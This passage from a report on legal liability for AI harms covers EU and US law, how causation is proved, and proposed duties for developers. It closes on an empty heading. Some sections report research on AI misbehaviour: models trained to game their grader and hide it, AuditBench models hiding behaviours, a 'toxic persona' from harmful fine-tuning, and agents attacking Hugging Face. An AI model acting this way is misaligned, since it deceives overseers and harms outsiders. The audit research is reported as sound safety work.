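The directive covers financial loss only if it follows from other covered damage, such as the wages the patient loses because of her injury. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses its AI agent causes. Under the directive, a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent only loses their money.

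This directive would therefore not help several people who sued in North America. Moffatt lost money on an air fare, Walters complained of damage to his reputation, and Mobley alleges discrimination, so they would have to use other laws, such as those on contracts, defamation or equal treatment. Hugging Face could not claim either, since it is a company, and the directive treats leaked data differently from destroyed data.

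### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission had proposed a second law for some of these cases. The AI Liability Directive, published in 2022, would have applied to claims under national law that require fault, including claims by businesses. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, and it would have eased the proof of causation. To benefit, a claimant normally had to show that:

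1. the defendant had broken a duty meant to prevent the harm;
2. the breach had probably influenced what the AI system produced, or failed to produce; and
3. that output, or its absence, had caused the damage.

The court would then presume that the breach caused the output. Suppose a developer fails to check its training data, and its software wrongly reports to a small company's bank that the company is insolvent. The company could show that it lost a loan because of the report, but it might never be able to prove that better data would have changed the report. Under the presumption, it would not have had to prove this, though it would still have had to prove the developer's fault.

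The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. What such a claimant must prove still depends on national law, so it can differ from one country to the next.

Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes a debate, revived by incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, about who should be responsible for harm during testing, before a system goes on sale. The product directive offers little help because it covers products that a company has already supplied or begun to use commercially in the EU.

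Stanciuc reports that in a European Parliament debate on 22 October 2026, the Socialist member Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, said that people hold the manufacturer liable when a phone charger explodes, and asked for a law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

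Van Sparrentak's comparison works better for the product directive, which already treats AI that injures someone much like a charger that does. The case for another law rests on financial losses, harm to businesses and accidents during tests. Kokalari's answer does not deal with these, because the AI Act can prevent some harm and punish some companies but does not compensate anyone.

### Industry's objections and consumers' replies

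While legislators were negotiating the product directive, trade associations for technology and medical-device companies objected that its disclosure rules and presumptions together came close to reversing the burden of proof. They also feared for companies' trade secrets and warned that strict liability for software would raise insurance costs and discourage small firms. The law firm Covington (2025) expects the directive to lead to more claims.

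BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, thought the proposal did too little. It wanted manufacturers to bear the burden of proof from the start and to lose the development risk defence, arguing that consumers cannot be expected to explain how complex software failed.

The final text falls between these positions. The patient with the monitor still has to make her claim plausible, and to get the broadest presumption she must also show that a defect is likely. Industry reasonably objects that "likely" and "excessive difficulties" are vague, and companies will not know how strict these terms are until courts apply them. But a stricter test would mostly benefit makers of systems that nobody can explain. The French company chose a model that keeps changing, and it can record the changes much more easily than the patient can.

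### Which countries have adopted it

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many will miss the deadline. In August, Reed Smith counted three that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany has since finished, bringing the total to at least four. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria had only a ministry's draft on 4 December.

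National versions may also differ where the directive does not clearly allow it. Finland's and Sweden's drafts use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the broadest presumption easier to obtain. The directive generally forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own, so courts may have to decide whether the Finnish and Swedish wording is valid.

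A country's delay in changing its law matters to victims because a person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. If the patient had bought her monitor in a country that had not yet changed its law, the court would have to interpret the old rules in line with the directive as far as their wording allowed. If that was not enough, she might have to sue the state for the compensation she lost because of the delay.

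## How can anyone prove what went wrong in a trained model?

Whichever country's law applies, somebody has to find out what the silent monitor did that night and why. European presumptions reduce what the patient must prove, but the manufacturer can rebut them with evidence. American plaintiffs usually have to start without such presumptions.

A simpler accident shows what the evidence might be. A man asks a chatbot how to take his blood-pressure tablets, it tells him to double the dose, and he collapses two days later. A court may have to answer three questions, and evidence that settles one may be useless for the others.

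| Question | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Did the model give that advice? | Logs, a preserved copy of the model, repeated runs |
| Did the advice cause the collapse? | Medical records, what the man did next, rates of collapse among users |
| Which development choice caused the advice? | Comparisons between versions, training-data attribution, interpretability |

### Did the model produce this output?

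A user may have a screenshot, but screenshots are easy to fake and usually leave out the earlier messages. A complete log records the whole exchange, the time, the version of the model, the system prompt and any web pages the model consulted. Changing any of the model's inputs can change its reply, so an expert needs all of them to reproduce the incident.

If there is no log, the expert can put the man's question to a preserved copy of the model. One safe answer proves little, because chatbots choose their words partly by chance. If dangerous advice appears in an average of one in 10,000 replies, the expert has a 63% chance of seeing it in 10,000 attempts and needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance. Reproducing the advice would show only that the model could have given it to the man.

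None of this is possible if the company has deleted the model. Keeping a model is feasible, and in November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the parameters of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists.

Logs can sometimes show who was at fault without anyone examining the model. In December 2017 a self-driving car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, began to change lanes in San Francisco, moved back and hit a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson. In their report, police blamed Nilsson for overtaking unsafely. He sued, alleging that the car itself had driven negligently. Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, uses the case to argue that the detailed records such cars keep can reveal fault without anyone finding a faulty line of code. A second-by-second record of both vehicles' positions would have been more useful to Nilsson than any explanation of the car's parameters.

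Victims still have to obtain the records. After the Key Largo crash, the car sent a record of the collision to Tesla's servers within minutes and deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the record, until a hacker working with their experts recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding the record.

In the United States, a company must preserve relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it then carelessly loses electronic records that cannot be replaced, a federal court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side's case. But the court can tell jurors to assume that the records were unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive its opponent of them. A company that routinely deletes its logs after 30 days has usually not broken this duty if it deleted them before anyone complained.

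Once its logging duties apply, the EU's AI Act will generally require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. That is long enough to preserve evidence for most car crashes, but perhaps not for an illness that takes a year to diagnose.

Keeping everything for longer would harm users' privacy. In May 2025 a New York judge hearing copyright claims by The New York Times and others ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had deleted themselves. The order applied until September. A company could preserve evidence with much less harm to privacy by keeping old versions of its models, which contain far less about individual users, and saving full conversations only after a complaint or a sign of danger.

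### Did the output cause the harm?

Even if a log confirms the advice, the man may have ignored it or collapsed because of an infection. A count of his remaining tablets and a blood test would reveal more about what happened than any study of the model.

If such evidence is missing, lawyers can borrow from cases about toxic exposure. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of a manual for American judges, distinguishes general causation (whether something can cause a disease) from specific causation (whether it caused this person's disease). Studies of groups deal with general causation, so a court has to infer specific causation from them.

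Suppose that in a year 3 of every 10,000 people who use one version of the chatbot collapse, compared with 1 of every 10,000 similar people who don't use it. The relative risk is 3. Of every three collapses among the version's users, one would have happened anyway, so the probability that the version caused a particular collapse is:

(3 − 1)/3 = 67%

This is above 50%, the usual standard of proof in American civil cases. Any relative risk above 2 meets that standard, and the 1994 edition of the judges' manual, quoted by the legal blog Schachtman Law, used the same threshold.

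Broadbent (2015), in *Epidemiological evidence in law*, writes the formula as 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, and treats the result as a minimum. One reason is that smoking can cause cancer in someone who would have developed it anyway. The formula can also give too low a figure when a chatbot prevents some harm as well as causing it. Suppose that, among 100,000 users, its advice prevents five of the ten collapses that would have happened without it but causes 25 new ones. The total is 30, so the formula gives 67%, although the chatbot caused 25 of the 30, or 83%. A relative risk below 2 therefore doesn't prove that the advice was harmless.

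A small sample can also make a version look harmful when it has no effect. If each group contained 10,000 people, there would be only four collapses in all. Even if the version had no effect, at least three of the four would happen among its users 5 times in 16, or 31% of the time, by chance. With a million people in each group, the counts would be about 300 and 100, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

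The groups may also differ in health. Suppose that 10.5 of every 10,000 seriously ill people collapse each year, and 0.5 of every 10,000 others, whatever chatbot they use. If 25% of the version's users are seriously ill but only 5% of the comparison group are, the two rates will be 3 and 1 per 10,000, even though the version caused none of the collapses. Developers may hold the best evidence here, because they often give an update to randomly chosen users before releasing it to everyone. Random choice makes the groups similar in health and everything else, apart from differences due to chance.

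Even a sound average may not apply to the claimant. If the version causes harm only by giving bad advice about doses, someone who never asked about doses has a much weaker case than the 67% average, while the man whose log contains the advice has a stronger one.

*Causal inference based on counterfactuals* notes that courts also count something as a cause if it made the harm happen sooner. Relative risk can miss this. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives the example of an exposed person who dies during a study and an unexposed twin who dies later, but before the study ends. Each group has one death, so the relative risk is 1, even though the exposure hastened one of the deaths. The judges' manual gives this as a reason for caution about the threshold of 2. Schachtman Law's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) disputes the point, because researchers can calculate the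 relative risk for particular periods after exposure. For the chatbot, they could count collapses in the week after each piece of advice.

A fixed threshold can also make the developer pay too much or too little in total. If 300 users collapse and the version caused 200 of the collapses, all 300 users can show a probability of 67%, and the developer pays for 100 collapses the version did not cause. If 180 collapse and the version caused 80, each claimant can show only 44%, and the developer pays nothing. Paying every claimant in proportion to the probability would correct the total but undercompensate everyone the chatbot had injured. Hilbert points to American compensation for radiation exposure, which is paid when the exposure is at least as likely as not to have caused the harm, with the remaining doubt resolved in the claimant's favour.

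### Which development choice caused the output?

An expert with access to preserved versions of the model can change one thing at a time and repeat the man's question. In this invented example, the expert asks it 10,000 times under each condition.

| Condition | Dangerous answers |
|---|---|
| Exactly as the man used the chatbot | 400 |
| Without the deployer's system prompt | 390 |
| Without the earlier conversation | 410 |
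| With the model as it was before fine-tuning | 10 |

The results suggest that the fine-tuning caused the problem, and they largely rule out the deployer's prompt. To find out which part of the fine-tuning was responsible, the expert would have to repeat it with different data or a different reward.

Such experiments identify causes but do not show how to divide responsibility. Suppose a model gave the dangerous advice only when it had been fine-tuned to sound confident and its prompt told it never to refer people to a doctor. Removing either the fine-tuning or the instruction would eliminate the advice, so by this test the fine-tuner and the deployer would each account for all of it.

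Retraining a model without the suspect data is the most direct test of the data's effect, but the result can still be unclear. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes a small language model that was trained on Wikipedia and learned about 660 of the facts tested. The researchers then trained a second model without the sentences that linked the two halves of each fact, such as Paris and France. The second model failed on only 261 of those facts. It may have learned the others from indirect evidence or from sentences that the filter missed. So a developer could remove the documents that state a dangerous dose, retrain the model, and find that it still recommends that dose.

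#### Tracing an answer to its training data

Training-data attribution is an attempt to estimate the effect of removing a training example without retraining the model. As *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains, it would normally take far too much computing to retrain once for each example. Influence functions, a method from 1970s statistics that Koh and Liang adapted to deep learning in 2017, use this formula instead:

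influence of z on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, q is the output under investigation, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss, as in the training step. The Hessian, H, measures how quickly the gradient of the average training loss changes as the parameters move. The product H⁻¹∇L(z) estimates the direction in which the parameters would shift if z were left out of training, and multiplying by ∇L(q)ᵀ converts that shift into a change in the loss on q. Dividing the result by the number of training examples gives the estimated size of the change.

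In the one-parameter pedestrian detector, every term is a single number. The pedestrian who scored 0.31 has a gradient of −0.69. If a training photograph of a signpost has a gradient of 0.20 and the curvature is 0.2, the influence is −0.69 × 0.20/0.2, or −0.69. With 1,000 training photographs, removing the signpost would lower the loss on the pedestrian by about 0.0007, from 1.17. The photograph made the detector slightly worse at recognising her, but the effect is too small to reasonably blame it for the accident.

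The formula assumes that training ended at a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Sindlinger and colleagues note that neural networks usually violate these assumptions. Because training is partly random, the true effect of removing an example also varies from run to run, and the method can miss effects that examples have only as a group. For a model with a billion parameters, H would have a billion times a billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions fragile and inaccurate on larger networks. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), estimates for large language models can only weakly match what happens when researchers change the data.

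Sindlinger and colleagues tested the method on behaviour that their models were known to have learned from particular sentences. They checked how many of the ten sentences ranked as most influential were of the kind that had taught the behaviour. For grammatical patterns, the best results ranged from 30% to 86%. For facts, they were 35% on one collection of texts and 26% on Wikipedia. Most of the other highly ranked sentences for the Wikipedia facts mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris without France. These models were small, but an earlier study of models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters found documents supporting a fact among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

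Tracing what a model learned back to particular training documents is harder when many documents teach the same thing. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. A method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when there was one per fact, but less than 10% when there were 50. An ordinary keyword search did well throughout, because the invented facts contained distinctive names.

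Yu and colleagues also found a partial remedy. With the usual loss, a word's gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. A word the model predicts with 99% confidence therefore contributes very little, even if it is the word that states the fact. Using a loss without this factor, and counting only the highest-scoring words in each document, raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. The improvement may well be smaller on real pretraining data.

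Repetition also raises a legal problem that better methods cannot solve. If 50 web pages recommend the dangerous dose, removing any one of them might not prevent the harm, so no single page counts as a cause under the test of whether the harm would have happened without it. When two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone, American courts generally treat each fire as a cause. The more useful question about a developer is whether it should have filtered out all 50 pages.

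American federal judges consider whether an expert's method has been tested and how often it goes wrong. On present evidence, an influence score alone should not persuade them. Experts can better use the score to find suspect documents, then remove those documents and retrain the model. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever attribution method supports their claim. Courts could reduce this risk by making both sides name their methods before seeing the results.

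#### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research examines a model's internal activity instead of its training data. Wang and colleagues used it at OpenAI to find the "toxic persona" in models with emergent misalignment. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into features that people can often name, and then:

1. ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after harmful fine-tuning, and measured how strongly each of 2.1 million features responded;
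2. selected 1,000 features whose activity had risen;
3. strengthened each of these in the original model, and kept the ten that did most to produce malicious answers;
4. read the texts that activated those ten most strongly, to work out what each one represented.

The researchers changed the features and watched the effect, which gives better evidence of cause than a correlation. But this evidence identifies only a mechanism, and a court still has to connect that mechanism to somebody's decision.

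The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the usual tests still found no misalignment. A developer monitoring that feature would have had a warning. If such monitoring becomes common, failing to do it could be evidence of carelessness.

OpenAI's researchers had an easier task than most investigators would. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, could reproduce it easily, and were comparing two models separated by a short period of fine-tuning. The dangerous advice the man received, by contrast, might be a rare reply from a model that had been through months of training.

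In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed would score highly with the program grading its answers, even when the program was wrong, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model, without knowing how it had been trained, to test whether they could find the problem.

| Teams | Access | Found the hidden objective |
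|---|---|---|
| Three | The model's parameters and training data | All three |
| One | Conversations with the model only | No |

The successful teams used interpretability techniques, searches of the training data and carefully chosen questions. The result suggests that access matters a great deal, but only one team worked without it.

In a larger test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an AI investigator 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 undesirable behaviours and not to admit it. Allowed ten guesses, the investigator identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time through ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used another model to write many varied openings for the tested model to continue, which requires no access to the parameters. Tools that examined the models' internal activity did less well, and one lowered the success rate to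 22.3%.

An injured person's expert may therefore learn a lot by questioning a model well. But investigators in the study by Sheshadri and colleagues only had to name the behaviour to succeed. A plaintiff who wants to show why the model behaves that way will usually also need the developer's records.

### When can a court infer fault from the accident?

In 1863 a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window in Liverpool onto a man named Byrne. He could not show what anyone inside had done wrong, but the court held that the accident itself was evidence of negligence. Lawyers call this rule *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". It generally applies when an accident of that kind rarely happens without carelessness and the defendant controlled whatever caused it.

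Courts have drawn similar inferences about software. In 2013 a federal judge in California let a claim proceed over a Toyota that had allegedly accelerated by itself, although the plaintiff's experts could not find the exact fault in its code. Casey argues that such inferences, supported by data logs, can deal with most automated accidents without new liability rules.

Whether an accident is enough to infer carelessness depends on how often careful developers have the same accident. Suppose 10% of pedestrian detectors come from careless developers and miss 5 people in 10,000, and the other 90% miss 1 in 10,000. Careless developers then account for 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or 36%, of the missed pedestrians, so a miss alone does not show that carelessness was likely. If the careful developers' detectors missed only 1 in 100,000, the careless developers' share would be 85%. The inference therefore becomes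 fairer as careful developers' detectors improve.

Hilbert would go further and presume that a system is defective if it causes a foreseeable kind of harm. The company would then have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk. The strongest reason for this is that the company has the evidence. The EU's presumptions are based partly on the same idea, but a claimant has to meet more conditions to use them.

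Critics object that a presumption of carelessness can make careful developers pay for accidents they could not have prevented. Suppose carelessness caused 40 of 100 accidents, but victims can prove it in only ten. Courts would decide 30 cases wrongly under the usual burden of proof. Now suppose developers must prove they were careful, and no careless developer manages to do so. If careful developers succeed in 50 of the other 60 cases, courts would decide only ten wrongly. If they succeed in only 20, courts would decide 40 wrongly, ten more than under the usual burden.

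A careful developer that kept records can prove what it tested and why it released the model. Proving that no better design existed would be much harder, because there is always another dataset or reward to try. A fairer rule would let the victim see the developer's test results and then propose alternative designs, and would require the developer to answer only those alternatives.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) opposes special rules for new technologies, arguing that general tort law is usually adequate and that large companies tend to shape such rules and benefit from them. This concern applies to record-keeping requirements, because a large developer can spread the costs over far more customers. But the argument for shifting the burden of proof doesn't depend on AI. A court could apply the same rule to any defendant that alone holds the evidence or that failed to keep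 evidence it should have kept.

### How much of the opacity is technical?

Hilbert treats opacity mainly as a problem of unequal access to evidence. That describes much, but not all, of what the man who collapsed would want to know.

| What he needs to know | Would access and good records be enough? |
|---|---|
| What the chatbot told him | Yes |
| How often that version gives such advice | Yes, if the company kept the model |
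| Who knew about the problem and approved the release | Usually |
| Whether a different reward would have prevented it | Only with further training, which may be expensive |
| Which documents taught the model the advice | Only approximately |
| Why it gave that reply on that occasion | Often not, even for the developer |

Most claims depend on the first four rows. A court can find a company careless for releasing a chatbot that often recommended dangerous doses in the company's own tests, even if nobody can explain how the model's parameters produced that advice. The last two rows matter more when a claimant blames a particular data supplier, or when someone needs to know whether a repair has removed the cause or only suppressed the symptom.

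## What duties have been proposed for developers of trained systems?

Logs and test results help a victim only if they show that the developer broke a duty it owed her. Under existing law, that is usually a duty to take reasonable care or to sell a product without defects, and courts work out the details after each accident. Legislators, law professors and campaigners have proposed more specific duties, of five main types.

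| Design | Pressure to prevent harm | Compensation | What the victim must prove | Burden on useful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory duty of care | Good if courts can tell what care was reasonable | Only if the developer was careless | Carelessness and causation | Moderate, because the standard is uncertain |
| Strict liability | Strong, up to what the developer can pay | Good, up to the same limit | Mainly causation | Heaviest for free or cheap models |
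| Named responsible company | Strong if a regulator can withdraw approval | Depends on the insurance rules | Little about who was at fault | Approval before release |
| Compulsory insurance or a fund | Strong only if precautions lower the price | Usually the most reliable | Sometimes only the injury | Premiums or levies |
| Regulation with a safe harbour | Only as good as the rules | Poor if the developer complied | That the developer broke the rules | Compliance costs, but fewer lawsuits |

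Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report* (2025) recommends investigating how to combine several approaches for AI agents. British law on self-driving cars already combines several.

### Reasonable care or strict liability

By creating a duty of care, legislators can settle questions that a court would otherwise have to decide in a negligence case, such as whether the developer owed the victim a duty and which tests it should have run. The policy analyst Allie Maloney argues for such a duty to protect children who use chatbots in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026). Companies would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm, test whether their products are safe for minors, and publish the results. No federal law now specifically requires such tests.

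Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, defends ordinary negligence, with qualifications, as the main basis of liability for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies adapt. Its great advantage is that a court can apply the same flexible standard to a chatbot, a hacking agent and whatever developers build next. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo says negligence law can push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

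Someone harmed by an AI system needs lawyers and experts to use what the company discloses, and people with small claims can't afford them. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, goes further and calls proof of negligence or a defect "an impossible burden" when the evidence is inside a few companies. That is too strong, since courts can order disclosure, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have traced failures to particular decisions.

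The Future of Life Institute's model bill for US states would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness, a defect or a lack of human control. The institute compares such models to ultra-hazardous activities, such as blasting with explosives, for which American courts already impose strict liability. Courts generally reserve that rule for activities that stay highly dangerous despite reasonable care and that few people carry out. A test that lets hacking agents operate without their usual safeguards fits this description better than ordinary chatbots, which too many people use to qualify. Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful.

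Negligence and strict liability differ economically mainly in who pays for harm that remains after a developer has taken every reasonable precaution. Suppose a model still causes $30 million of harm a year and earns its developer $20 million in profit. Under negligence, the developer pays for none of that harm and keeps the model on sale. Under strict liability, it would lose $10 million a year, so it would withdraw the model or raise the price. If users gain nothing beyond what they pay for, withdrawal is the right result. If they gain another $40 million a year, withdrawal costs society a net $30 million a year. A developer that gives its model away can't raise the price to cover its liability, so strict liability could be especially hard on free models.

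Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, has a different objection to strict liability. Many scholars argue that if victims can't prove carelessness, companies should pay for all the harm they cause, with their insurers compensating people. According to a summary on the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* page, Geistfeld thinks this argument ignores the cost of compensating injuries through liability insurance. An injured person's health insurer can often pay for treatment without a dispute over who caused the injury. The objection is serious for common, minor injuries but weaker for people without good insurance, and health insurance alone gives the developer no reason to be careful.

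### When the harm is larger than the company

Liability rules cannot make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion is preparing a release that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a $50 million precaution would remove the risk.

| | Society | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $100 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected loss | $100 million | $20 million |
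| Gain from the precaution, after its cost | $50 million | −$30 million |

A developer that cares only about money will skip the precaution. Skipping it is negligent under Judge Hand's formula, because the precaution costs $50 million and would prevent $100 million in expected harm. But victims who proved negligence after the disaster could not recover more than $20 billion. Strict liability has the same limit. The precaution saves the developer money only if the developer is worth more than $50 billion, because 1/1,000 of $50 billion is $50 million.

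A developer worth $1 trillion could pay for the whole disaster, so the calculation matters most for smaller companies and for even larger harms. It could also matter for a rich company that puts its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets, because American law does not normally make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts.

Character.AI shows that the problem can also arise without a disaster. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and that Disney was opening the bidding for a licence to its technology at $20 million and hiring much of its staff. In an American bankruptcy, injured people with unpaid claims usually share what remains after secured lenders are repaid. A buyer can often acquire the technology without taking on the old claims. A chatbot's technology could therefore stay in use while people it had allegedly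 harmed received only part of what they were owed.

### Weil's punitive damages

Courts cannot collect enough money from a developer after a catastrophe. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes that they charge for the risk beforehand, when a smaller accident shows that a developer has been taking that risk. Courts would award punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation.

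Suppose the same release has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a smaller accident, with a loss of $5 million, and the precaution would prevent both. The developer already expects to pay $20 million for the catastrophe, which leaves $80 million of society's expected loss uncovered. To make up the difference, a court would award punitive damages of $80 million divided by 1/10, or $800 million, after the smaller accident. The developer's total expected payment becomes:

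$20 million + 0.1 × ($800 million + $5 million) = $100.5 million

The $50 million precaution is now well worth buying, and a developer worth $20 billion can pay the award. An event like the break-in at Hugging Face might justify such an award, because the measurable loss was small compared with the harm agents outside their developer's control could do.

American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement that Weil would drop in these cases. The US Constitution is a harder obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful, and the $800 million award would be 160 times. In 2007 the Court held that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, and nearly all of the $800 million represents possible harm to such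 people.

A court would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000, the correct award would be $80 million, but the court could not reliably distinguish between the two probabilities using existing evidence. The award can also encourage the wrong precaution. A developer could save up to $80.5 million by preventing only the smaller accident, which would remove the warning and leave the catastrophic risk unchanged. Weil's method works best if the two kinds of accident have the same cause and remedy.

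### Insurance and compensation funds

Compulsory insurance makes more money available to victims. If the $20 billion developer also had to carry $30 billion of cover, a fair premium for the catastrophic risk would be $30 million. An insurer that saw the developer take the precaution could drop that charge. The precaution would then save the developer $50 million, made up of the $30 million premium and $20 million of its own expected loss, which is exactly what the precaution costs. Any further compulsory cover would make the precaution worth buying, and victims would share at least $50 billion after a disaster.

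The AI policy researcher Cristian Trout has argued for compulsory insurance modelled on the nuclear industry's. Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each nuclear plant's operator buys private cover, and if the damages from an accident exceed it, every operator of a large reactor contributes. The total available is roughly $16 billion. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later helped to write the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, also suggests a collective scheme for catastrophic risks.

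Contributions from other companies help victims but cost the careless company nothing, so a pool needs some other way to encourage care. American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants through an organisation they founded after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. AI developers compete much more directly and might be reluctant to let rivals see their models.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance against hacking, doubt that insurers would make AI much safer. Insurers have struggled to learn which precautions prevent attacks, and they have less experience with AI. Some would prefer not to insure AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. If the law required developers to buy insurance that nobody would sell, it would in effect ban their work.

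A compensation fund can pay victims without anyone having to establish who was at fault. A tax on each dose funds the US vaccine compensation programme, which uses a table of recognised injuries. Someone who suffers a listed injury within the listed time doesn't normally have to prove that the vaccine caused it. A similar fund could suit frequent AI harms with a recognisable pattern, but it would be hard to write a table for a general-purpose chatbot. A flat levy also charges careful and careless developers the same amount, so it does little to prevent harm.

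### The company that answers for a car's driving

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which followed a 2022 report by the government's law reform bodies, requires each self-driving car to have an "authorised self-driving entity". This is a company, probably the car's manufacturer or software developer, identified before any accident happens as responsible for how the car drives. It must have enough money and expertise for the job. Before approving a car, the government must also be satisfied that it can drive safely and legally without a person watching the road.

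While the car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat does not commit an offence if it speeds or runs a red light, but must still take over after proper warning. A regulator can fine the company, order it to correct a problem or withdraw its approval. Withholding safety information is a crime, with heavier penalties if it leads to a death or serious injury. The Act requires safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers, so the company can't argue for a lower standard because its detector was trained.

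Compensation comes mainly from an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then claim against whoever was responsible. A pedestrian the detector missed would not need to find out who chose the footage or the threshold. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

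William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer, have proposed a similar rule for American states. The manufacturer would be legally responsible if the computer drove less carefully than a competent person. This rule suits cars better than general-purpose models, because driving is one well-defined activity and the manufacturer usually controls the updates. Axios gives the example of a business that builds an agent on an open model and runs it on a cloud company's computers. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted there, would usually put the main responsibility on the largest developers, but give hosts and deployers a share if their choices contributed to the harm. Holding a single company responsible would be simpler for victims, provided that it could recover money from the others afterwards.

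### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study whether the most sophisticated robots should, in the long run, become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The resolution also mentioned compulsory insurance and compensation funds.

The proposal to make robots legal persons had a precedent in companies, which are legal persons without minds. But a company gets money from investors and customers, while a robot has only what somebody gives it. If a manufacturer sets up an electronic person with €1 million and it causes €5 million of damage, the victim loses €4 million, and the manufacturer has capped its own liability even though it could have paid. An insurer could cover the difference, but it could do so just as easily if the robot were not a legal person.

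More than 150 experts in law, robotics and ethics opposed legal personality for robots in an open letter in 2018. They wrote that the idea rested on an overestimate of what robots could do, and that the legal personality of companies depends on the people behind them. The European Commission never proposed it, and in 2020 Parliament itself said that AI systems have no legal personality. The EU instead made software a product under its new liability directive. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) offers American states a model law that takes the same approach.

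### Safe harbours

Ball worries most that broad tort liability could end the rapid innovation American software companies have enjoyed. In the Hyperdimensional essay, he suggests two compromises. Developers could accept a central regulator in return for strong limits on lawsuits, or they could earn protection by following good practice set by the industry or a standards body. Under the second, a company with a better idea could ignore the standard and risk lawsuits without that protection.

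He also sketches a more ambitious system in which AI programs negotiate a contract for each commercial use and companies that take part are protected from tort claims. A developer might accept much more of the risk when the customer is a florist than when it is a hospital. The contracts could pay outsiders, but an outsider such as Hugging Face, which did not negotiate with OpenAI before the agents attacked it, would have no say in the terms.

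Legislators have proposed narrower safe harbours. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill to protect developers whose tools licensed professionals use, if the developers are open about how their models work. NBC News reported that the bill would leave doctors and lawyers responsible for their decisions and give developers no immunity for recklessness or wilful misconduct. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* notes that some state proposals would protect companies that follow the risk framework of NIST, a federal standards agency. That framework describes how to manage risk but does not set a maximum error rate, so a company could follow it conscientiously and still release a dangerous model.

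Senator Josh Hawley has objected to letting AI companies write the rules for their own industry. His objection is stronger if following those rules would also protect the companies from lawsuits, because full immunity would give a developer no financial reason to act on a danger that only it knew about. A better compromise would be to presume that a developer took reasonable care if it followed the rules, unless the victim proved that the developer knew the rules were inadequate.

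### What California and New York have enacted

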